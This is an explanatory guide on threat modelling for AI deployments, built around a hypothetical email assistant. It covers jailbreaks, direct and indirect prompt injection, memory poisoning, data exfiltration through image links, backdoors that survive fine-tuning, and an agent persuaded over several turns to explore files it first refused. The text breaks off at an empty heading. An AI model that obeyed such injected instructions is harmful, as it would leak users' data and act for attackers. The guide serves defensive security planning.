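# Threat modelling for new AI uses: telling realistic attacks from laboratory demonstrations

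## What a threat model is and what counts as a real attack

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, from whom, how harm could occur, and what the system's owners will do about it. Engineers have long written threat models for ordinary software. Organisations that use AI systems, such as a chatbot on a shop's website or a program that answers email, now need them too. Researchers have published many attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes the academic literature as extensive but documented operational incidents as relatively few. An organisation with a fixed budget has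 to decide which attacks to prepare for, and news coverage is a poor guide because journalists use the word "attack" for anything from a university experiment to a theft.

### The basic words

A bicycle locked with a thin cable outside a railway station illustrates the basic terms. The bicycle is the *asset*, which *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter on securing AI systems, defines as anything of value that requires protection. Theft is the *threat*, something that might happen. NIST's glossary lists many official definitions of *threat*, including the "potential cause of an unwanted incident". The thin cable is the *vulnerability*, a weakness that exists whether or not a thief ever walks past. An *exploit* is the tool used to take advantage of that weakness. Here it is a pair of bolt cutters, in computing it is usually a piece of software, and with language models it is often just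 text.

A *control* is any measure that makes an attack less likely, less damaging or easier to detect. Locks, theft insurance and cameras are all controls. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* lecture notes define the term more narrowly, as something that removes or reduces a vulnerability. That would leave out insurance and cameras, even though they come out of the same budget as locks.

People use *attack* and *incident* less consistently. Suppose a guard interrupts a thief who has the cutters around the cable but has not yet squeezed. The Brooklyn notes use "attack" only for actions that do harm, whereas the international standard ISO/IEC 27000, which Pustozerova and colleagues follow, also includes attempts. The interrupted theft would be an *incident* under the NIST wording reproduced in ASPR's *Appendix B*, a US government glossary, because that wording covers "actual or potential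 jeopardy" to an information system. It would not meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires that harm occurred. Two databases that use different definitions can therefore publish very different totals for the same year, even if both count correctly.

A definition of "attack" that includes failed attempts is more useful to defenders, because even a failed attempt shows that somebody wants the asset. A *field attack* is an attempt by someone with a real motive to attack a system in use, whether or not it succeeds. A *laboratory demonstration* is an attack that researchers or testers carry out without malice, on a test system or a real product.

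### The four questions

Threat modelling took shape partly at Microsoft, from about 1999. Adam Shostack, who worked on it there, later boiled the practice down to four questions, and Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains why each has the wording it has:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

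The questions apply outside computing too, and Shostack remarks that they work for crossing a busy street. A company could ask them about a planned AI assistant that would read its incoming email, summarise it and send replies.

The team answers the first question, "What are we working on?", by drawing a picture of who can send text to the assistant, which files it can read and what it can do. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that tries to analyse everything it is building ends up reopening old decisions, and changing finished software is expensive.

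The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain, so that managers and engineers can answer it together without first arguing over what a threat is. Their answers might include a stranger's email containing instructions that the assistant obeys, the theft of an employee's password, or the assistant sending a customer the wrong price list with no attacker involved.

The team can respond to each answer in four broad ways, which Shostack takes from risk management: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer the risk. The company could require a person to approve every outgoing message, which mitigates the risk of a hijacked assistant, or take away the assistant's ability to send mail, which eliminates that route. It might accept the occasional bad summary and transfer the risk of a large loss by insuring against it. A decision *not* to do something is also worth recording. Shostack's example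 is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. The company never uses the pictures again but has to secure them for as long as it keeps them, so it is better off not collecting them.

The last question also appears as "Did we do a good *enough* job?" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners. Shostack sees the appeal of this version for beginners but objects that it is hard to say what good enough would be over the long run. AI makes that harder. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that some attacks on language models are unlikely ever to be fully preventable, so defenders can offer only statistical assurances. Whether it is good enough for a filter to stop 95 of every 100 malicious emails depends on how many arrive and what the ones that get through can do.

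A list of every conceivable attack is only a starting point for a threat model. According to the No Starch Press chapter, a good threat model also shows which attacks are most likely and most damaging for a particular organisation.

### The main attacks on AI systems

Most of the definitions below follow Vassilev and colleagues. The first four attacks were developed against models that classify or predict, though several also apply to language models.

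An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered, often in a way a person would not notice, so that a model misreads it. In well-known cases, vision models classified altered images of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

In *training-data poisoning*, an attacker adds or changes some of the data a model learns from. This may make the model less accurate in general, or it may create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a particular word.

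In *model extraction*, an attacker sends queries to a model and uses the answers to work out its design or parameters, or to build an imitation that performs about as well. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, because white-box access (full knowledge of a model's internals) permits stronger attacks than black-box access (only being able to send inputs and see outputs).

*Membership inference* means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on records of patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was among them reveals that person's diagnosis.

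Language models brought a new weakness because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. Anyone who can add text to that stream can try to give the model instructions.

A *jailbreak* is a user's request worded to get output the developer has tried to prevent. Common tricks include asking the model to play a character who has no rules and writing the request in code or a less common language.

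In *direct prompt injection*, the user types instructions meant to override those the application's designer placed ahead of the conversation. The user may want to read the designer's hidden instructions, see private data, or misuse tools the application controls. One message can be both a jailbreak and a direct injection, and many writers use the terms interchangeably.

In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the system will read while it works for somebody else. The attack can do the most harm when the system is an *AI agent*, in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending email or running code, and carries them out through tools. The person harmed is often the agent's own user.

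In a *supply-chain compromise*, the attacker tampers with something the organisation gets from outside, such as a dataset, a ready-made model, a software library or a plug-in. Researchers have shown that a backdoor in a ready-made model can remain after customers train the model further to adapt it.

### Five kinds of event

The headline "Hackers can hijack AI email assistants" could be based on any of five quite different events. The table lists them for the imaginary assistant above.

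| Event | What happened | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a test model | Researchers run a model in their own test set-up and it obeys a command hidden in a message. | Whether the finished product, with its filters and limited permissions, would obey. |
| Success on a real product | Researchers get the assistant as sold to forward a private file, using accounts they own. | Whether anyone with a motive will bother. |
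| Malicious payload in the field | A company finds an email from a stranger with hidden text telling AI assistants to forward files. | Whether any assistant read the text and obeyed. |
| Confirmed compromise | Logs show that the assistant sent a file to the stranger. | What the loss amounts to. |
| Measured harm | The company adds up the money it lost to a fraud based on that file. | How often the same thing happens elsewhere. |

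An attack can stall at any of these stages. Vassilev and colleagues list several cases in which researchers got past commercial malware detectors and an email protection system, and note that these did not lead to attacks in the wild. An attack can also skip the early stages, because criminals don't need a published paper to carry one out.

Readers most often misjudge the row about payloads. A payload is the text or file that carries an attack, and finding one shows only that somebody wrote it. When Google scanned public web pages for prompt injections in 2026, much of what its first searches found was harmless text from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. Even real injections may have little effect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports about 15,000 confirmed injections on real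 sites, some of them planted by site owners to protect their own content. In the researchers' tests, models obeyed the injections at most 8% of the time.

Conventional security has a well-tested rule for what counts as a real attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited. To list a flaw, CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Failed attempts also count, including those on a honeypot, which is a decoy set up to attract attackers. Scanning for weak systems, security research and proofs of concept (code that shows how an exploit would work) do not count.

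Carried over to AI, that test rules out both kinds of researcher success and admits confirmed compromise and measured harm. Payloads fall on either side of it. Hidden text that reaches the inbox of a working assistant is an attempt, even if the assistant ignores it. The same text on a web page that no AI agent ever visits is hard to call an attempt on anything. (MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI, uses a coarser scale of three maturity levels: feasible, demonstrated and realised.)

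### What confusing them costs

Treating a laboratory demonstration as a field attack leads an organisation to buy defences it may not need, some of them expensive. According to Vassilev and colleagues, adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a model during training so that it learns to resist, is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Real attackers may use much cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers overwhelmingly choose phishing, stolen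 credentials and supply-chain compromise, because these are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks on the model itself. A firm that spends its budget on adversarial training is therefore probably no safer if its administrators still have weak passwords.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an attack nobody has carried out will never happen. Google's researchers saw no significant number of advanced attacks on the web, such as ones using the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. They concluded that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. That is reassuring about the day of the scan but not much beyond it, because the prompts are public and take almost no effort to copy. According to CISA, publishing a proof of concept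 can make exploitation more likely, but it does not show that anyone has exploited the flaw or will.

Shostack points out that a team that discovers a risk late has fewer choices, and that changes become more expensive once other software depends on the part being changed. Before launch, the company with the email assistant can decide in an afternoon to bar it from writing to outside addresses. A year later, if the sales department relies on it to write to those addresses, the same decision means changing how people work. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that attacks on AI models deserve early mitigation even though they are rare, because the potential impact is high and the autonomy of agents may raise it further. The argument is persuasive when the early measure is a simple design choice, but much weaker as a reason to buy every expensive defence in the literature.

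### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

A threat model for a new AI use mainly covers attacks on an AI deployment, in which the AI system is either the target or the attacker's way in. News about "AI attacks" also covers criminals who use AI as a tool, for instance to write phishing emails, clone a voice or search software for flaws. The victims of these crimes may not have any AI systems themselves.

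Some cases are both at once, such as the fraudsters who showed deepfakes to a face-recognition service in 2020 to claim unemployment benefits. Jailbreaks are also hard to classify. Someone who talks a public chatbot into writing malware has defeated the developer's restrictions, but the eventual victim is a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues put this in its own category, *misuse enablement*. A company that only deploys a chatbot has narrower worries about jailbreaks, mainly what the bot might say under the company's name or do with the company's tools.

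Some attacks on AI systems also don't involve manipulating a model. Vassilev and colleagues leave these to the existing literature on cybersecurity, which is reasonable for a work about machine learning. An organisation drawing up its own threat model has to include them, because an attacker who can log in as the administrator doesn't need prompt injection.

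## Mapping a new AI deployment and listing what could go wrong

Teams usually answer Shostack's question "What are we working on?" with a *data-flow diagram*. Its four kinds of element are external entities (people and outside systems), processes that handle data, stores that keep it, and arrows showing data moving between them. Even a modest AI system's diagram fills a page. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a smaller company's software that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. It has 10 processes, three of which use a language model, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities.

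### Drawing the map

The company with the planned email assistant can start by following one email through the system. The email arrives at the mail server, and a program combines it with the company's standing instructions, some earlier correspondence and perhaps a price list, then sends it all to a model on a vendor's computers. The model returns text, the program carries out any action the text specifies, and a summary is stored for next time. Microsoft advises teams to draw the system as it really operates, since design documents tend to simplify it. The step that assembles the prompt is easy to leave out, but Microsoft treats it as a security boundary in its own right because unexamined assumptions about trust build up there.

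The team then lists every source of text, images or files that reaches the model and notes who can change each one. An email can include a subject line, a sender's display name, attachments and text inside pictures as well as its body. The assistant's own saved notes belong on the list too. *Runtime conventional security threats*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives the example of a customer-support system whose agents share a store of product knowledge. Somebody sends in a request containing an invented returns policy, an agent saves a summary of it, and other agents quote the policy to other customers. OWASP recommends applying the same checks to memory as to a message from a stranger.

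Stores of this kind can also leak. Many hold documents as *vectors*, lists of numbers that let software search by meaning. People can't read these directly, but OWASP cites attacks that recovered 50–70% of the words in stored sentences, and up to 92% of short texts exactly. The diagram should therefore give a vector store the same sensitivity rating as the documents behind it.

The next step is to identify the *trust boundaries*, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. The No Starch Press chapter divides an example system into a low-trust zone for the user, a medium-trust zone for the interface that receives requests, and a high-trust zone for the databases and the model. Placing the model in the high-trust zone makes sense if the concern is who controls the hardware, but it works poorly for an assistant that reads strangers'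 emails, because the strangers write part of the model's input. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, recommends treating the language model itself as a potential attacker and denying it anything an attacker shouldn't have.

On the assistant's diagram, that means drawing one boundary where the email enters the prompt and another where the model's answer becomes an action or a message. An answer can do damage even if it triggers no tool. OWASP describes answers that contain an image address with private data packed into it. The reader's software sends out that data as soon as it fetches the image.

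Finally, the team lists the tools, credentials and memory that the model can use, and writes down the worst action that each one allows.

| What the assistant can use | Access behind it | Worst action |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | The employee's whole mailbox | Finds a password-reset code and passes it on |
| Searching files | An account that sees every department | Quotes salary records to a customer |
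| Sending mail | Any address, inside or outside | Sends a contract to a stranger from a genuine company address |
| Saving notes | A store that all employees' assistants share | Saves false bank details, which later replies repeat |

The middle column often contains unexpected entries. nccdavid imagines a model that compares financial records and so can read several users' data at once, even though the ordinary interface shows each user only their own. Two permissions that are tolerable separately, such as reading private files and writing to strangers, can also be dangerous together.

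It helps to note next to each limit whether software outside the model enforces it. In another OWASP example, an attacker spends eight turns persuading a code-running agent to explore the computer's files, which it would have refused to do at the start. The agent runs the command, but a restriction on the directories it can reach stops the command from returning anything. If the prompt had merely asked the agent to stay in its own directory, the attacker could probably have talked it out of that too.

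### Listing threats with STRIDE

Once the map is finished, the team asks what could go wrong at each box and arrow. The most widely used aid is STRIDE, a Microsoft mnemonic for six kinds of threat. The examples below all concern the email assistant.

| Category | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An email imitates the company's standing instructions, and the model treats a stranger as its operator. |
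| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | An outsider with a stolen password edits the price list that the assistant consults. |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | The assistant sends a damaging email, and the logs don't show which incoming message prompted it. |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | Hidden text in an attachment gets the assistant to include another customer's order in its reply. |
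| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Somebody sends thousands of enormous PDFs, which use up the month's budget for the model. |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A stranger who can only send email gets the assistant to search internal files with the employee's login. |

The same threat can matter more in one deployment than in another. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review that applies STRIDE to several language-model deployments, rates an attack that wastes a model's computing time as more severe when the attacker needs no special privileges. A team that copies severity scores from someone else's table may also copy assumptions that don't hold for its own system.

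STRIDE is weakest at describing accidents. If the assistant quotes the wrong price by mistake and a busy employee approves the message, none of its six categories fits well. Microsoft wants threat models to include such accidents, especially when people rely on wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot.

### What ATLAS, OWASP and MAESTRO add

MITRE ATLAS arranges its techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, from early research on the target to the final damage, and illustrates them with case studies. This gives engineers and security staff a shared vocabulary. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reports in its assessment *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without one often overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. However, ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it is little help with honest mistakes. The No Starch Press chapter regroups ATLAS's contents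 by part of the system, because people new to security find it hard to see where the original headings apply.

The catalogue has gaps even within its own subject. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats and reports several that ATLAS lacked, including ways of stealing models through commercial interfaces. But 55 of the 93 came from academic papers, so a team that used this collection to fill the gaps would mostly be adding research results to its list.

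OWASP's lists are much shorter. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency (giving a system more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires) third. The other seven, in order, are supplier risks, poisoned data or models, runaway use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, flaws in vector stores, and careless handling of model output. OWASP (2025) also publishes a separate list for agents, headed by "agent goal hijack", in which hidden prompts make an assistant serve an attacker's purposes. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* mentions incidents behind that list in which false information held by one agent spread through a whole workflow.

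The ranking does not order risks by how often they occur. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners again put prompt injection first, even though relatively few incidents have been recorded. The 2026 edition of the ranking was the first to weigh their votes against a large body of incident data. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in an OWASP statement (2026) that the votes and the data agree most clearly on excessive agency.

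A team needs more than a threat's name and rank to decide where to put a control. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects that lists sorted by type of attack omit which component is exposed and how long the attack takes. For example, an instruction that works at once and one that sits in the assistant's memory for three weeks are both prompt injection, but a filter on incoming email might miss when the saved one takes effect. Researchers have also neglected slow attacks on the wider system. Chu sorted 116 papers into 144 entries by component and timing. In the categories for cooperation between agents, outside suppliers and governance, only 9 entries concerned attacks that act across sessions or lie dormant. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact count is uncertain.

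MAESTRO is a framework for locating threats in systems built from AI agents. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It has seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of people and other agents. A team looks for threats in each layer and then for failures that spread between layers. Version 2.0 has ten layers, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* page.

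The extra structure suits a system with several agents and suppliers, but for a single assistant it may only rearrange familiar threats. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* applies the layers to an agent that books flights. Its example for the foundation-model layer is a shortage of computing power, which STRIDE already covers under denial of service. Knowing the layer also doesn't show whether anyone is likely to attack it.

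### When to review the map

A threat model can go out of date faster for an AI system than for ordinary software, partly because an AI system receives instructions and data through the same channel. Somebody might therefore insert commands through any new source of documents. Microsoft notes that images and audio can carry commands too.

Another reason is that the same input can produce different results on different runs, so one failed attack proves little. Suppose a hidden instruction works in 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent. A team that tries it 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success at all, while an attacker who sends it 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one. How often a rare failure occurs also depends on the scale of the deployment. Microsoft warns that something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product.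 In an assistant that handles 500 emails a day, it would happen about once every five and a half years.

The system's behaviour can also change while the company's own code stays the same, for instance when the vendor replaces the model or a colleague edits a document that the assistant consults. An annual review would miss most of this. These changes should each prompt a fresh look:

| Change | What to check |
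|---|---|
| The vendor updates or replaces the model | Repeat the attack tests, because the old results describe the old model. |
| Somebody rewrites the standing instructions | Did any limit exist only in the deleted wording? |
| The assistant gains a tool or a wider permission | What is the worst action now, alone and together with the other tools? |
| The assistant gains a document source, file type or memory | Who can write to it? |
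| A person no longer approves each action | Which bad actions did that person catch? |
| The number of messages or users rises sharply | Will a rare failure now happen every week? |
| Something goes wrong, or nearly does | Was the route on the diagram? |

Most of these reviews can be short, since the team needs to revisit only the part of the map that changed. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) says that companies already have agents in production without corresponding threat models, and proposes running the analysis inside the automated process that tests and releases software. That should catch a new tool or an edited prompt if they go through the release process. It won't catch a vendor's unannounced update, so someone also has to watch for those.

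### How good the resulting lists are

Lists of threats easily become long. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. EC-Council, a training organisation, gives a more recent figure of 170 techniques, which probably includes the sub-techniques. A team that works through such a catalogue line by line will produce a long document that gives a common fraud the same space as a difficult laboratory attack.

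Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues showed the problem on a real system when they applied three threat-modelling methods designed with AI in mind to the email-reading software. Two of the methods listed prompt injection against all four processes examined. One process opens PDFs that arrive by email, and another prepares the company's own customer records. A stranger could surely send a PDF more easily than alter an internal record, but both processes received the same entry. One of the two methods offers guidance on setting priorities, which the team would have to apply as a further step.

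Longer lists weren't complete either. None of the three methods produced a threat involving the supply chain or excessive agency, even though the company rents its language models from outside. This was a single case, and the researchers left a category blank whenever the match was unclear. Still, the result is a good reason to write down the worst action each tool could take, which reveals excessive agency without any catalogue. The company's developers asked for templates and checklists because they wanted something that took little effort.

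Language models can now draft lists of what could go wrong, and studies of how well they do this disagree mainly because they measure different things. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, on two applications containing 70 deliberately planted flaws. ThreMoLIA identified 65 of them from diagrams and descriptions. Microsoft's older STRIDE-based tool identified 39 and missed all ten flaws in an AI customer-support feature. The comparison slightly favours ThreMoLIA because its best score on the larger application combines two runs. A more serious problem is that the scoring did not penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every known threat would have scored 70 out of 70.

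*Auspex* (2025) describes a test at the bank JPMorgan Chase that counted the irrelevant threats an AI tool produced. The tool used GPT-4-Turbo to draft threats for eight real banking systems, each of which a specialist had already modelled by hand. The specialists reviewed 246 drafted threats and rejected 85 of them, about 35%, as impossible or not really threats. Yet they had also agreed that 16 of the rejected threats were realistic, perhaps because a threat can sound realistic in general and still not apply to the system in question.

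*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between identifying broad categories of threat and identifying specific attacks. On 100 cloud-computing designs, the best model matched 98.7% of the STRIDE categories that experts had assigned, but no model matched more than 49.9% of the specific attack techniques. The 98.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a tool that named all six categories every time would have scored 100%. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 machine-drafted threat models with the work of novices and experts, and found the tools especially poor at producing the threats that experts had found. Current models are much stronger than those in the 2025 studies and would probably do better. Better results would not settle what a good threat model is, and *ThreMoLIA*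 (2025), an earlier paper on the same tool, states that no agreed benchmark exists.

*On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti) suggests that a useful description is tailored to the system, explains why the threat matters, and identifies the design flaw and a remedy. "Prompt injection: high" meets none of these criteria. A better entry for the email assistant would read: "Anyone who knows an employee's address can send a PDF with hidden text that makes the assistant search company files and email the results outside. A person should approve every message to a new outside address." If the team can't trace an entry along the arrows of its diagram, either the diagram is incomplete or the entry should be removed. For each remaining entry, the team should record any evidence that someone has carried out the attack. The ATLAS maturity filter that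 Cunningham (2026) describes is one place to start.

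## Who or what the threat comes from

The same hidden instruction in a PDF can be a serious threat from one sender and a negligible one from another. A fraudster who writes to thousands of companies needs only a few successes, while a rival firm that wants one contract may get three tries before somebody notices. An *attacker model* is the part of a threat model that records such differences. It states an attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget, and should also state how much failure and risk of detection the attacker will tolerate.

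### Describing an attacker

For the email assistant, three attacker models might look like this:

| | Bulk fraudster | Rival firm | Dismissed employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Money from anyone who pays a false invoice | One particular contract | Revenge |
| Access | Can send email | Can send email, and receives replies as a customer | A login that nobody has cancelled |
| Knowledge | Many companies use assistants of this kind | How the same product behaves on the rival's own account | File names and the assistant's standing instructions |
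| Budget | A few cents per target | Several thousand dollars | A few evenings |
| Tolerance of failure | Can fail 999 times in 1,000 | About three attempts | One or two attempts |
| Tolerance of detection | High, behind a false name abroad | Very low | May not care |

The attacker's goal should be something a person would want for its own sake, such as money. Making the model misread an email is only a step towards that goal, and an attacker who can get the money without that step will skip it.

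Access covers both what the attacker can see and what the attacker can change, and the two often differ. A stranger can put text in front of the assistant without seeing how the assistant responds, and then has to guess why a failed attempt went wrong.

An attacker's tolerance of failure affects how a team should interpret a success rate. If an attack works 2% of the time, a fraudster who tries it on 1,000 assistants can expect about 20 successes, while a rival who tries it three times on one assistant has about a 6% chance of succeeding.

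### When an attack is worth the trouble

An attack is realistic only if the attacker can expect to gain more than it costs and has no better way to reach the same goal. Let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the value of success to the attacker, and *C* the cost of trying, including labour and some allowance for the risk of getting caught. Let *p′* and *C′* be the chance and cost for the best alternative route. The attack then has to meet both of these conditions:

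*p*·*V* − *C* > 0

*p*·*V* − *C* > *p′*·*V* − *C′*

Suppose the contract is worth $20,000 to the rival firm. For $4,000, a specialist could write and test a hidden instruction with a 30% chance of making the assistant send the file. The expected gain is 0.30 × $20,000 − $4,000 = $2,000, so the attack is profitable on average. But a fake login page might cost $200 and have a 15% chance of capturing an employee's password, which would give access to the same file. Its expected gain is 0.15 × $20,000 − $200 = $2,800, so the fake page is the better choice for the rival even though it fails more often.

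Now suppose the company gives its staff login keys that don't work on fake pages, and phishing's chance of success falls to 1%. The expected gain from phishing drops to zero. The hidden instruction becomes the rival's best option, although nobody has improved it. A team should therefore repeat the comparison whenever it blocks an easy route.

The figures will usually be rough guesses, and a few are easy to get wrong. *V* is the attacker's gain, which may be tiny compared with the company's loss, especially if the attacker wants revenge. *C* can fall sharply when the same work serves many attacks. For example, a $4,000 instruction that works on 1,000 companies costs $4 per company. Comparing routes also means assuming that the attacker has to choose one, but an attacker with enough time can try both. An attack that fails the comparison deserves a lower priority but could still happen.

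A person who wants free use of a commercial model could try to build a copy of it from its answers, but stealing a customer's access is much less work, and real thieves do take such short cuts. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, a credential that lets software send requests to publicly available models.

### How research assumptions compared with practice

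Researchers who study attacks on AI did not always ask what an attacker would gain. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined defences against adversarial examples and found that well over fifty papers assumed roughly the same rules. The attacker is given an ordinary input, such as a photograph, may change it only slightly by some mathematical measure, and wins if the model then gets it wrong. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and could not find a compelling example.

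Papers often used altered stop signs and self-driving cars to justify studying attackers who can make only small changes to an input. Gilmer and colleagues point out that somebody who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

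Gilmer and colleagues' other examples involve real attackers with much more freedom than the rules allow. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing try to get past software that recognises copyrighted video by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Their viewers don't mind obvious changes as long as they can watch the fight. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study cases like this, along with spam and malware, where attackers already had a reason to fool a model.

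In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers were doing. Gradients here are calculations that show which small changes to an input will push a model towards a mistake. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident in which anyone had used gradients. They then examined three case studies.

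Vassilev and colleagues describe a phishing detector. Most of the pages that confused it were unlike anything in its training data. Researchers closely examined a smaller group of pages, which used tricks that had been around for decades.

Another was Facebook's system for detecting spam. Each of its several layers combines machine learning with other methods, and the first layers block attacks that rely on sending many messages. Deep learning, the technique that most research papers attack, works best in the bottom layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past every layer without immediate feedback to learn from.

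The last case study was a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Researchers usually measure how demanding an attack is by counting queries, but here the attack with fewer queries probably took more of somebody's time. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

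The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited their work for the absence of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade software that detects network intruders.

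Even an attacker who wanted to use the methods in the papers would often lack the necessary access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked on AI in industry and asked what outsiders could access in one of their projects. The rows below don't add up to 100% because some people gave other answers or none.

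| Part of the system | Not accessible | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Inputs (sending queries) | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Outputs | 37% | 49.1% |

Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both the model and the ability to send it inputs, which white-box attacks with adversarial examples require. 34.6% gave outsiders the access that black-box attacks require. Most of the black-box methods that Grosse and colleagues looked at needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but respondents seldom set a limit in that range. About 15% allowed fewer than 100 queries and a similar share allowed any number, although owners of unlimited systems can usually add a cap. Even with enough queries, an attack may fail. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks work less well on commercial cloud services than research papers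 suggest.

Papers on poisoning made similarly generous assumptions about the attacker. In 13 of 16, the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of respondents took that much of their data from public sources. However, 48.1% adapted models from someone else, and an attacker who tampers with such a model doesn't need access to the company's own data.

Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack they studied were possible against some respondents' systems, and respondents could only report the routes they knew about. A bigger limitation today is that the survey, from mid-2023, left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Many companies that deploy AI now build on that kind of ready-made model.

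### What agents have changed

Most of the systems in those studies were classifiers, which decided whether an email was spam or whether a road sign was a stop sign or a speed limit. An attacker who fooled one got a wrong label and still had to turn it into something valuable. Fooling an agent can give the attacker something valuable directly, because the agent can send the contract itself. The attack is also easier to carry out, since it may be a paragraph of ordinary English that requires neither gradients nor an account on the system.

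Agents also let outsiders submit inputs but see nothing else, a kind of access that used to be uncommon. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 7.4% of respondents gave outsiders only this access. Anyone who emails the assistant or runs a web page that an agent might read has it.

The economic test still applies to these attacks, but comparing routes matters less when both are very cheap. One email from a fraudster can contain a false invoice to deceive the employee and a hidden sentence to deceive the assistant.

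Technical skill is also a weaker guide to who might attack, partly because criminals now use AI to cut costs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The results challenged the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how much risk they pose. An attacker model should therefore include what the person wants and what they can reach, as well as their skill level.

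### Harm with no outside attacker

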